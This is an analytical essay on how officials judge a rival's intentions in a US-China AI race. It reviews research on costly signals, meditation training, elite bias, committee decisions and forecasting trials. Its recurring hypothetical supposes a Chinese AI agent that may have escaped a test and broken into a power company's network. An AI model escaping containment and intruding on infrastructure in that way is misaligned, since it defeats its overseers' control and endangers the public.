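People who favour dialogue reply that a government's actions can reveal intentions that its words hide. A costly signal is an action that an honest government would be willing to take but a dishonest one would not, because it would lose too much. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested such signals on 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, in a two-round game. "Benign" players earned most when both sides cooperated, and "hostile" players earned most by betraying a partner who cooperated. Each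 player knew only the chance that the other was benign.

In the second round, a hostile player earned $1 for betraying a cooperator, 67 cents if both cooperated, 33 cents if neither did, and nothing if the other player betrayed her. The first-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by a stake, α, which ranged from 0.2 to 2. Pretending to be benign in the first round therefore cost her 33α cents, whatever the other player did. If this persuaded the other player to cooperate in the second round, she gained 67 cents. Pretending was worthwhile if

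increase in the chance that the other player cooperates > α/2

At a stake of 0.2, it was worthwhile if it raised that chance by more than 10 percentage points, but at a stake of 2 it could never be worthwhile.

The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stake and nearly 85 percent at the highest, and their partners put more trust in moves made at higher stakes. But many benign players were too frightened to cooperate at the highest stake, so signals worked best at middling stakes. Even there, distrust often prevented cooperation. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs who were both benign failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, although the theory predicted that they could succeed.

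A government risks little by signalling restraint on AI in a speech. It would risk far more by letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centre if it were secretly racing ahead, though an honest government might also refuse for fear of losing trade secrets. The Soviet Union set a Cold War precedent in 1986 when it let American scientists install earthquake sensors near its main nuclear test site, where the sensors could help show whether outsiders could detect secret explosions.

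Private channels also let leaders make concessions that would often make them look weak in public. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, a promise that helped end the Cuban crisis. Privacy makes candour easier but does not guarantee it, since Dobrynin had passed on a falsehood a month earlier.

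An official can also check what a rival tells her against sources that the rival does not coordinate, such as chip orders, electricity contracts, job advertisements and engineers who have moved abroad. Ten Chinese experts who all repeat one ministry's position count as one source.

Propaganda can be informative to someone who knows how its producers work. After the Second World War, the political scientist Alexander George compared what American analysts had inferred from Nazi broadcasts with captured German records. Most of the inferences he could check were right. The analysts had asked why the Germans were saying a particular thing to a particular audience at that moment, rather than taking the broadcasts at face value.

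That kind of reading takes expertise in the language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". If an interpreter translates a Chinese official's call for AI *anquan* as "AI safety", an American listener may think of systems that escape human control when the official means protecting the state from foreign software.

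## Meditation and compassion training

An official can misread an accurate translation of a Chinese statement because she is tired, frightened or angry. Contemplative training (meditation taught as a skill) might help her notice her state of mind and think more clearly, though it would not add to her knowledge of China.

### What the courses teach

In mindfulness meditation, people pay attention to the present, including their own thoughts and feelings, without judging it. Beginners usually focus on their breath, notice when their mind has wandered and bring it back. *Effects of an 8-Week Mindfulness Course on Affective Polarization* (Simonsson, Bazin and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical programme, with a weekly 90-minute class and 20 to 30 minutes of daily practice at home. Students start with the breath and body, move on to worries and difficult feelings, and turn to kindness only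 in the sixth week.

Loving-kindness meditation, also called befriending, aims to change feelings directly. The meditator wishes herself happiness, health and freedom from suffering, then wishes the same for a loved one, a stranger, a difficult person and all living beings. An American official could choose a Chinese minister as her difficult person. Compassion meditation focuses more on sharing other people's suffering, though Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, note that researchers often fail to explain how the two differ.

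Suppose an official hears that a Chinese AI agent has broken into an American power company's network. If her training works, she notices that she is angry and recognises the anger as a feeling rather than as evidence about Beijing. Rahrig, Beloboradova and colleagues (2024) call this "meta-awareness" in *Managing emotions in the age of political polarization*. She then waits before responding, which gives her time to ask whether someone ordered the attack or the agent escaped from a test. Her concern for people on both sides also makes her less willing to retaliate.

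Noticing and waiting could make her more accurate, but only if she uses the time to find out what happened. Wider concern affects how much she minds harming Chinese people, but it doesn't help her work out who ordered the attack.

A calmer official may also raise the alarm less often without getting any better at telling attacks from accidents. Suppose she judges 100 incidents, of which 20 are deliberate attacks by Beijing. Before training, she recognises 16 of the attacks and wrongly blames Beijing for 40 of the other 80 incidents. Afterwards, she recognises 12 attacks and wrongly blames Beijing 22 times. Her mistakes fall from 44 to 30, but she now misses eight attacks instead of four. By the usual statistical measure, her ability to tell the two kinds of incident apart has hardly changed. If c is the harm from a missed attack, counting a false accusation as 1, then

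harm before training = 4c + 40

harm after training = 8c + 22

She does more harm after training if c is above 4.5.

### Short meditations and automatic bias

In 2015 Lueke and Gibson reported that ten minutes of guided meditation reduced students' implicit bias about race and age, compared with ten minutes of listening to natural history. *Calm and smart*, a review of meditation and decision-making, gives effect sizes that correspond to roughly half a standard deviation on each test.

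*Meditation in the Workplace* (Williams and Polito, 2022) repeated the age test with the same recordings and found no effect in a preregistered experiment with 47 Australian office workers or in a second experiment with 119 students. The student experiment could reliably detect only effects about as large as the original one, so meditation may still have a smaller benefit. Neither experiment retested race, and nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of the original race result. Even if that result were replicated, the effect might not last, because other methods in Lai's larger tests changed implicit racial preferences for only a few hours or days.

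Williams and Polito also retested a finding more relevant to policy, that meditation reduces the sunk-cost bias. This bias is the tendency to persist with a failing project because of what it has already cost, as an official might with an expensive AI programme. In an earlier experiment, 78 percent of students who meditated for 15 minutes resisted the bias, compared with 44 percent of those who let their minds wander. Meditation made no significant difference in either of the new experiments. The shorter meditation used in these experiments may explain this, but the earlier result may also have come partly from mind-wandering increasing the bias in the comparison group.

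Somewhat longer practice has not clearly worked better. Vieth and von Stockhausen (2026), in *Effects of mindful breathing meditation on stereotype expression*, ran two randomised trials in Germany with 45 or 80 minutes of training in total. In the first, 96 people had less than a second to decide whether a Black or White man in a picture was holding a gun or a harmless object. In the second, 69 people did a similar task with knives and with Turkish and German men. In both trials, stereotypes influenced the meditators' decisions more after the training than before. This is weak evidence of harm, because the increase was not reliably larger than the change among people who had listened to podcasts, but the researchers had predicted the opposite. In the first trial, relaxation exercises reduced the influence of stereotypes compared with meditation.

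Vieth and von Stockhausen also describe a trial in which Hunsinger and colleagues gave police officers an eight-week mindfulness course and tested them on the gun task. The course had no effect, but the officers had shown no racial bias on the task beforehand.

### Trials in political conflicts

In *Increased Support for Political Compromise in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, Alkoby, Halperin and colleagues (2017) studied something closer to judgments about an adversary. Their participants were 88 Jewish Israelis at a university, 42 who had just finished a mindfulness course and 46 who were waiting to start one. The researchers randomly chose about half of each group for ten minutes of training in reappraisal, which here meant looking at upsetting pictures with a scientist's detachment.

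Everyone then watched a member of parliament from a Palestinian-Israeli party give a harsh speech against the Israeli government. Afterwards they rated, on six-point scales, how threatening they found Palestinians in Israel and how much they supported compromise over territory, Jerusalem and refugees.

| Training | People | Perceived threat | Support for compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 3.95 | 3.20 |
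| Mindfulness | 20 | 2.67 | 3.93 |
| Reappraisal | 23 | 3.10 | 3.88 |
| Both | 22 | 2.77 | 4.24 |

Mindfulness was associated with a much lower sense of threat, but its effect on support for compromise fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Ten minutes of reappraisal worked about as well as the whole mindfulness course, although only the reappraisal groups were told to control their emotions during the speech.

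Participants chose their own course dates, so those who took the earlier course may already have differed from the rest. One of the researchers taught one of the courses. The published figures for negative emotion vary too widely to fit a six-point scale, so the paper must have misreported either the scale or the figures.

Nobody checked whether the lower threat ratings were more accurate. One of the statements was that Israeli Palestinians had always threatened Israel's security. A person could come to reject it because she had thought harder about the evidence or felt calmer.

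Simonsson and colleagues ran a preregistered trial of an eight-week course with 177 Oxford students, who either took it immediately or joined a waiting list. They measured hostility between supporters of remaining in the European Union and supporters of leaving. Students rated their warmth toward each side on a 100-point scale, and the gap between their own side and the other fell from 43 to 31 points in the course group but rose from 37 to 39 in the waiting-list group. A month later the gap was about 32 points in both groups, although it had fallen more in the course group because it started larger.

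The students also rated how honest, selfish or open-minded each side was. These ratings are closer to beliefs than ratings of warmth are. On average, the course members' ratings were as biased towards their own side after the course as before. About 94 percent of the students were Remainers, so the trial provides little evidence about Leavers.

A single session had a smaller effect in a larger preregistered trial. In *Bridging the (Brexit) divide*, Simonsson, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) had 922 British adults listen to either a ten-minute befriending meditation or a talk about mindfulness in the same voice. Immediately afterwards, the gap in warmth was 29 points among those who had meditated and 33 among those who had heard the talk, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The meditators also saw themselves as having more in common with the other side, which, as with perspective-taking,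 could encourage mirror imaging.

Other trials have been less favourable. *Making peace with disliked others* (Schroter and Jansen, 2022) tested a short loving-kindness meditation on 69 students and found no clear improvement in their feelings about public figures they disliked. Rahrig and colleagues randomly assigned 72 liberal-leaning Americans to two weeks of training in either mindfulness or reappraisal, then showed them inflammatory political news. The mindfulness group was more likely to report the highest possible levels of anger and disgust, but the two groups did not differ in their attitudes to Republicans. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether mindfulness increased anger or reappraisal reduced it. The mindfulness group may also have reported their feelings more fully because they had practised noticing them.

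The most encouraging result comes from a school programme. *Reducing Israeli-Jewish Pupils’ Outgroup Prejudice with a Mindfulness and Compassion-Based Social-Emotional Program* reports that pupils became less prejudiced towards Israeli Palestinians and more willing to meet them. The improvement lasted six months, through a violent escalation of the conflict, while the comparison group's attitudes worsened. But this was a broad course for children, so it is unclear how much the meditation contributed or whether adults would respond the same way.

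### What the reviews disagree about

Kreplin and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults and pooled the 16 that reported enough data. Meditation increased compassion by about 0.8 standard deviations. It reduced prejudice by only about 0.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. Many of the compassion studies used a questionnaire about self-compassion, so part of the larger effect was people becoming kinder to themselves.

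The review is best known for finding that compassion increased significantly only when one of a study's authors taught the meditation or when the comparison group was a waiting list. However, neither condition clearly changed the size of the effect. The estimated effect was almost the same against active comparisons, such as watching a nature video, as against waiting lists (correlations of 0.37 and 0.36), though the estimate for active comparisons was much less precise. The effect was larger when an author taught the course (0.42) than when someone else did or participants followed recorded or written instructions (0.26), but that difference was not statistically significant.

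The low quality of the trials is a stronger reason for doubt. Kreplin and colleagues rated 61 percent of them weak and none strong. In about half of the trials, the meditation teacher was also one of the study's authors, and only one trial included a measure of how much participants expected the meditation to help. In one study, the researchers treated a p-value of 0.069 as marginally significant when it favoured meditation and as not significant when it did not.

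Later reviews, which cover more studies than Kreplin and colleagues did, are more favourable. *Spreading positive change* (2023) cites increasing evidence that mindfulness and compassion meditation improve relations between groups. A later meta-analysis of 42 samples, with 3,229 participants, found that mindfulness training reduced bias by 0.56 standard deviations, though the analysis combined bias against other groups with people's bias against their own. Some benefit to attitudes seems likely, but pooling more trials does not remove faults that many of them share. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) notes that no meta-analysis has directly shown that mindfulness reduces ideological hostility or violence between groups.

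Meditation can increase kind feelings without making behaviour kinder. *Effects of loving-kindness meditation on prosocial behavior* (2024) found a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations over active comparisons across earlier studies, but mixed effects on donations in its own three experiments. In *A brief induction of loving kindness meditation to reduce anti-fat bias* (2024), Lee, Ghanei and Tomiyama found that meditation increased empathic care but did not reduce bias against fat people. Meditators were more likely than the control group to behave in a stigmatising way. *How to create a mindful community of practice* (2025) warns that evidence of an effect on behaviour is especially doubtful when helping requires a sacrifice. Holding back an AI training run while a rival might go ahead would be a large one.

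### Members of Parliament and Marines

Two teachers from the Oxford Mindfulness Centre gave the first eight-week meditation course for British MPs and peers in early 2013, according to Prospect. Over the next ten years, more than 300 members of both houses and about 800 staff attended courses or classes, according to OM Magazine's *Mindful politics*.

Many of the politicians say the training helped them control themselves in hostile exchanges, engage better with people they disagreed with, and feel more empathy for constituents. The Mindfulness Initiative, which supports such training, collected politicians' reflections in a 2023 report. It recommends the training partly to help them "disagree better", according to Radboudumc's *Mindfulness in Westminster*. But the politicians had volunteered for the courses, and those who disliked the training had little reason to stay or contribute to a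 report.

The best experimental evidence on this curriculum comes from Simonsson and colleagues' study of Oxford students, because it tested the same course that politicians took. Nobody appears to have measured whether the course helped MPs judge their opponents more accurately, let alone a foreign government.

Research on mindfulness in the US military has concentrated on attention and memory. In 2010 the neuroscientist Amishi Jha and colleagues reported on 31 Marines who took an eight-week mindfulness course while preparing to deploy, and 17 in another unit who did not. They tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. Working memory declined in the untrained Marines and in those who took the course but practised little, and improved in those who practised most. The researchers had not assigned the training at random, and Marines who were coping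 better may have found more time to practise.

In a larger study in 2015, Jha and colleagues compared 40 soldiers who mainly did exercises in their course, 40 who mostly heard about stress and resilience, and 24 who had no training. Both trained groups had fewer lapses on a dull test of attention than the untrained group, and the group that mainly did exercises performed best. Neither study measured how participants judged an enemy's intentions.

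### Whether calm is worth training

These military results support the strongest argument for meditation. An official responding to the power company break-in would have to keep several explanations in mind while colleagues demanded an answer. If training protected her working memory, she might be less likely to settle on the first explanation. If it also helped her delay an angry order by an hour, technicians might have time to trace the attack. Both benefits could matter even if meditation didn't change how she felt about China.

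Meditation is also easier to offer than a workshop on empathy for Beijing. A hawkish official might refuse to attend the workshop but take a meditation course to sleep better or cope with stress. Alkoby and colleagues suggest that people who meditate for their own wellbeing may become more conciliatory as a side effect, though their small, non-randomised study is weak evidence for this.

The case against relying on meditation is that it can make people calmer without correcting their mistaken beliefs. An official who firmly believes that China is racing to build superintelligence could become better at concentrating on how to beat it. Critics make a similar point with the example of a sniper who is fully aware of his body, thoughts and feelings as he pulls the trigger. *How to create a mindful community of practice* also cites evidence that mindfulness can reduce guilt and the wish to make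 amends. An official who felt less troubled by the harm her own side had done might be less likely to ask whether that harm had provoked a rival.

Governments can also create a delay without teaching anyone to meditate. They could require a second official to approve any retaliation, or require an hour's wait unless an attack is still under way. Such a rule would apply to people who never meditate, although it would not improve their concentration while they wait.

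To find out whether meditation has any effect of its own, researchers need a convincing comparison. Kreplin and colleagues describe one by the psychologist Jonathan Smith, who invented a meditation technique, wrote a 71-page manual praising it, and had an assistant who believed in it teach it to participants. The technique consisted of sitting in a dark room for 20 minutes twice a day and thinking about whatever they liked.

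A trial could randomly assign analysts to real meditation, this sham version or no training. All of them would then judge disguised cyber incidents under time pressure. In some of the incidents, investigators had later established that a government was responsible, and in others they had ruled it out. The researchers would count missed attacks and false accusations separately.

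## Whether the results carry over to officials at work

Most participants in experiments on perspective-taking, meditation and corrections of mistaken beliefs have been students or members of the public rather than analysts. Officials have more experience than these participants, but they also work in groups, answer to superiors and often leave the final decision to someone else.

### Whether officials respond as other people do

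Political scientists sometimes run the same experiment on officials and on ordinary people. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from 26 such studies, whose elite participants included politicians, civil servants and military officers. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, the treatment's effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 pairs, or 12 percent. This suggests that an exercise that works on the public should work on officials too.

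Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived many checks but questioned how much it means. Only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on the elites. If a treatment changes nobody's mind, officials and the public will seem to respond alike. Among the treatments that affected both groups, 63 percent had significantly different effects on the two. That figure may be too high, because significant effects from small samples tend to be exaggerated, and exaggerating the effect in one group can make the groups look more different than they are.

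Small samples of officials can also hide real differences. Suppose an experiment has 50 officials and 500 members of the public in each of two conditions. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between the two groups' responses, that difference must be about

2.8 × √(2/50 + 2/500) ≈ 0.59 standard deviations

If a course improved the public's judgment by 0.3 standard deviations and did nothing for officials, researchers comparing the two groups would usually find no significant difference in its effect.

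In more direct comparisons for two of the methods, experience helped little. Friedman's officials were about as overconfident as online workers who took the same survey, and Green and Armstrong's naval postgraduates were no better at role thinking than second-year students. But Kertzer's elites were mainly people in government, so his comparison is weak evidence about the heads of AI companies.

Officials can also misjudge people they have ample opportunity to understand. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and four colleagues compared seven pairs of American surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They mostly relied on a stereotype of the public instead of assuming that it shared their own views. If American officials misjudge Chinese leaders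 in the same way, telling them to set their own views aside would not help, because those views would not be the source of the error.

Experience may even make some biases worse. Reyna and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave intelligence agents, college students and older adults 30 choices between a safe option and a gamble. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Participants can save 200 for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The same choice can be worded as letting 400 people die for certain, or taking a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. People tend to choose the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although the outcomes are identical.

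The agents were more inconsistent than the students and more confident in their choices. Reyna and colleagues attribute this to intuition built through experience. An official who made the same mistake about AI might prefer a cautious export rule to a gamble when told the rule would preserve two months of a six-month lead, but prefer the gamble when told the rule would lose four months.

The sample was only 36 agents, all from one federal agency, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2013). Choosing consistently between gambles is also a different skill from working out what a foreign government wants. The result is a reason not to assume that professionals need less training than students, but it does not show which training they need.

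### A sense of power

Unlike most experimental participants, American and Chinese officials also act for very powerful states. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2025) argues that feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition, which leads them to see more threats. He asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would soon have a nuclear bomb and had a 10 percent chance of eventually using it against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful and that an attack had a 90 percent chance of destroying the neighbour's nuclear programme. Others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 percent chance of success.

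The people leading the stronger country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a 0-to-10 scale, even though the chance of a nuclear attack was the same. The effect was larger among those who already believed other countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults and added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. People leading the stronger country were more likely than that group to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their assessment and much more willing to attack.

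The stronger group's willingness to attack is poor evidence of misjudgment, because Pomeroy had told them that an attack would probably work and had told the weaker group that theirs would probably fail. His evidence about intuition has the same problem. One of his measures of intuitive thinking was agreement that risky military action now was better than possible losses later, which is a reasonable view for someone with a 90 percent chance of success. The difference in perceived intentions is harder to attribute to the odds each group was given, but it is small.

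To see whether real elites show the same pattern, Pomeroy reanalysed interviews with 245 Russians in government, the military, business, the media and universities. Those who thought Russia had become stronger under Vladimir Putin saw more threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine, even after he accounted for membership of the ruling party. People who believe Russian state television might hold both views without either causing the other, so Pomeroy also told some Americans that US power had risen over the past decade and others that it had fallen. Those told it had risen were more likely to believe that the country faced many security threats.

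Part of the psychology behind his argument is shaky, because he cites the 2006 experiment on power and perspective-taking that Many Labs 3 failed to replicate. If he is still right, Americans who are confident of their lead in AI may be more suspicious of China than those who think the lead is slipping. Reassuring officials that their country is ahead would then be a bad way to calm them.

### Whether colleagues correct one another

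An official usually takes her estimate to a meeting, where colleagues might correct her mistakes. Averaging greatly improved the answers in the fifty-analyst trial of competing hypotheses. But the researchers averaged the answers of analysts who had worked alone, whereas committee members discuss their estimates before combining them.

Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion removes three biases that can make people more aggressive. The first is taking bigger risks to avoid a loss, as an American might do if she thought China was about to overtake American laboratories. The second is assuming that harm was deliberate because it was severe. Someone might call a Chinese AI agent's intrusion an accident if it slowed a website, but an attack if it caused a blackout. The third is reactive devaluation, or thinking less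 of a proposal because the other side made it. An official with this bias would support an inspection scheme drafted in Washington and reject the same scheme if it came from Beijing.

In three large online experiments, groups were as biased as individuals. Whether a group was hierarchical or its members had equal standing made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more prone to disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), Kertzer said that the tendency to take risks when facing a loss may even grow when people decide together.

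Averaging the members' views would not remove a bias they all share. Discussion could still help if one of them noticed the bias and said so, but this happened too rarely in these experiments to matter.

In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues examined judgments about an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Groups started with significantly higher estimates of resolve than individuals and changed them less in response to new information. First impressions may therefore matter more in a committee than any signal the adversary sends later, even a costly one.

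The two effects can add up when a committee starts with a more extreme view than its members and then gives new evidence too little weight. Suppose individuals think there is a 60 percent chance that China would refuse any limit on training runs, while a committee puts it at 70 percent. China then opens a data centre to inspectors, which is three times as likely if it would accept a limit as if it would refuse one. By Bayes' rule, an individual's odds of refusal should fall from 1.5 to 0.5, or 33 percent, and the committee's from 2.33 to 0.78, or 44 percent. If the committee moves its log odds only half as far as it should, it ends at 57 percent. That is too high given the evidence, even if the inspection turns out to be a ruse and China would refuse.

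In *Are more heads more motivated than one?*, Gangadharan and Grossman report an experiment on how self-serving motives affect beliefs. Groups and individuals began with similar beliefs, but the groups became more pessimistic and less accurate over time. The groups with the strongest self-serving motives sent the most messages. Members of an agency may likewise discuss a question at length because they have a lot at stake, rather than because they are examining the evidence carefully.

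In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers who forecast in teams were more accurate than those who forecast alone. The teams knew their forecasts would be scored, could see how they were doing and had no boss among them to please. Few government committees work like that. An agency could copy part of this by having committee members write down their probabilities before and after a meeting, and scoring both.

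### From a course to a decision

Training can improve an agency's estimates only if analysts use what they learned at work. For *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and about a third said they never used structured analytic techniques. Analysts trained in the techniques were more likely to use them (Cramér's V = 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Analysts who thought the techniques valuable were also more likely to use them, though that association was weaker (0.23).

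We can't tell from the survey whether training caused the difference, because enthusiasts for the techniques may have signed up for more training. Analysts at the European Union's intelligence centre made little use of the techniques, even though most had received some training. The matrix of competing hypotheses did poorly in trials, so some of the analysts who ignored it may have lost nothing. But analysts might also ignore a better method, so an agency that taught one would have to check whether they used it.

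Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and whether analysts used these procedures, though with a sample of 80 he could have missed a modest one. Time pressure may do more harm by changing the judgments themselves. In another of Pomeroy's experiments, Americans read about a hypothetical future crisis over Taiwan. Those who had to answer quickly were more likely to see China as a serious threat and to think it had aggressive intentions. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, likewise associates quick, intuitive thinking with retaliation and standing firm, and careful thinking with diplomacy.

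These experiments could not show whether the hurried answers were less accurate, since a rival in a real crisis may actually be aggressive. But they suggest that an official's judgment in calm training poorly predicts her judgment in a crisis. Trainers could test people both with and without a deadline.

Analysts also have reasons to agree with their superiors. Suppose an analyst privately thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is sprinting to superintelligence. Her director has said in public that it certainly is, and she expects him to be satisfied with 60 percent. If she reports the midpoint, she will write 45 percent. If a course then improves her private estimate by 10 points, her report will improve by only 5. No amount of calibration training would recover the other 5 points, because she is deliberately reporting a number she doesn't believe.

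Analysts may fear being punished for unwelcome judgments. In the spring of 2025, the US National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. The Trump administration had claimed that it was, in order to deport alleged members quickly. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics said she was punishing an unwelcome answer. Whatever her motive, an analyst could reasonably hesitate after this to give the White House unwelcome news about China. In August, Gabbard announced plans to cut her office, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, by more than 40 percent.

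Even an honest and accurate estimate may not influence the decision. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged adversaries' intentions. She studied British views of Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The agencies relied mainly on the adversary's military capabilities, while leaders gave more weight to their own theories and to vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings.

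Leaders are not always wrong to do this. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several meetings, while many American analysts still doubted that Soviet aims had changed, and Reagan was closer to the truth. But Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away wrongly believing that he would keep his word. An American president who has met Xi Jinping may know something that the analysts do not, or may have been charmed.

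Leaders also interpret the same signal differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) gave members of Israel's parliament a hypothetical dispute in which a country sent costly signals of its resolve. The signals worked on average, but how credible a member found them depended on whether the member was a hawk or a dove, not on military or political experience. A hawkish president and a dovish one could therefore read the same well-calibrated estimate of China and still disagree about how credible an offer of inspections was.

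Advisers matter as well as leaders. Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues analysed 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely a conflictual decision became, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. They could not assign advisers at random, and a president who already expects a fight may invite more hawks. Still, the finding is a reason to train the people who speak in the meeting as well as those who write the papers for it.

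### A trial that an agency or company could run

Artner and colleagues suggested that controlled experiments could test structured techniques under conditions similar to those in American agencies. Such experiments would also work for testing other kinds of training. The Good Judgment Project's short course has the best record on forecasts of real events, so an agency could start with that course and add examples about Chinese AI.

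The organisers would recruit analysts, policy officials and, if possible, a few of the people they brief. They would randomly assign half to the course and half to an equally long class on something useful but unrelated, such as writing clearer memos. The second class matters because people who know they have had no training may try less hard. Before either class began, the organisers would publish the question format, the scoring rules and the planned analysis. People who did not design the course would write the questions and score the answers.

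Everyone would then estimate the probabilities of about 40 events that could happen within six months. Some questions would depend heavily on what Chinese leaders want, such as whether Beijing will send a minister to the next round of AI talks, or whether it will limit mineral exports after a new American chip rule. Others would concern capabilities. Half the participants would see each question worded the opposite way, to offset people's tendency to agree with statements. The set should include some events that specialists think are almost certain, so that people can't improve their scores just by making more cautious estimates.

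The Brier score would be the main measure of accuracy. To measure discrimination, the organisers would also calculate how often each person gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, a figure that does not change if someone simply becomes more cautious.

Participants would rate their feelings towards the Chinese government separately and say which of several policies they would recommend. If they became more accurate but no friendlier, the agency should count that as a success.

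Six months after the course, everyone would answer a new set of questions without a refresher, some of them under a tight deadline. The organisers could then put some participants into committees of five and compare each committee's estimates with the average of its members' private estimates. They could also ask for a short policy memo, with instructions that don't mention the rival's reaction. Graders who did not know who had taken the course could then check whether each writer had considered that reaction.

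Such a trial needs a lot of people. The briefing in Friedman's study improved officials' average Brier score by 0.017. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the organisers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of that size with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.08² / 0.017² ≈ 347

or about 350. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent error rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. The standard deviation is an assumption. Friedman's results imply a figure nearer 0.07, which would reduce the requirement to about 270, but scores on a shorter or more varied set of questions could vary more. Other circumstances change the number as well:

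| Circumstance | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Everyone completes the trial | 350 |
| A fifth drop out before the follow-up | 440 |
| Organisers assign whole units of ten, whose members' scores have a correlation of 0.05 | 510 |
| The average gain is a third smaller because a third of trainees never use the method | 790 |
| Organisers adjust for an earlier test that has a correlation of 0.6 with the final score | 225 |

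Assigning whole units to receive training or not would stop trained analysts from passing tips to untrained colleagues at the next desk, but the study would need more participants. The easiest way to reduce that number is to test participants before the training, which would take under an hour.

Recruiting more people cannot make up for having too few independent questions. If all 40 questions were about the same chip rule, the result could depend on one decision in Beijing, however many analysts took part. The questions should therefore cover separate events, and the organisers should repeat the trial in another year.

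Few agencies have 700 people who work on China, let alone on Chinese AI. Several allied governments could pool their analysts, or one agency could include analysts who cover other countries and give each of them questions about a rival in their own region. An AI company would find it harder. If it had 60 people working on policy and strategy, with 30 in each group, it could reliably detect only a gain of

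2.8 × 0.08 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.058

which is more than three times what Friedman found. The company could still contribute by using the same course and questions as other companies and combining the results. It would have to promise staff that their managers would not see individual scores, or they might give the answers that they thought the chief executive wanted.
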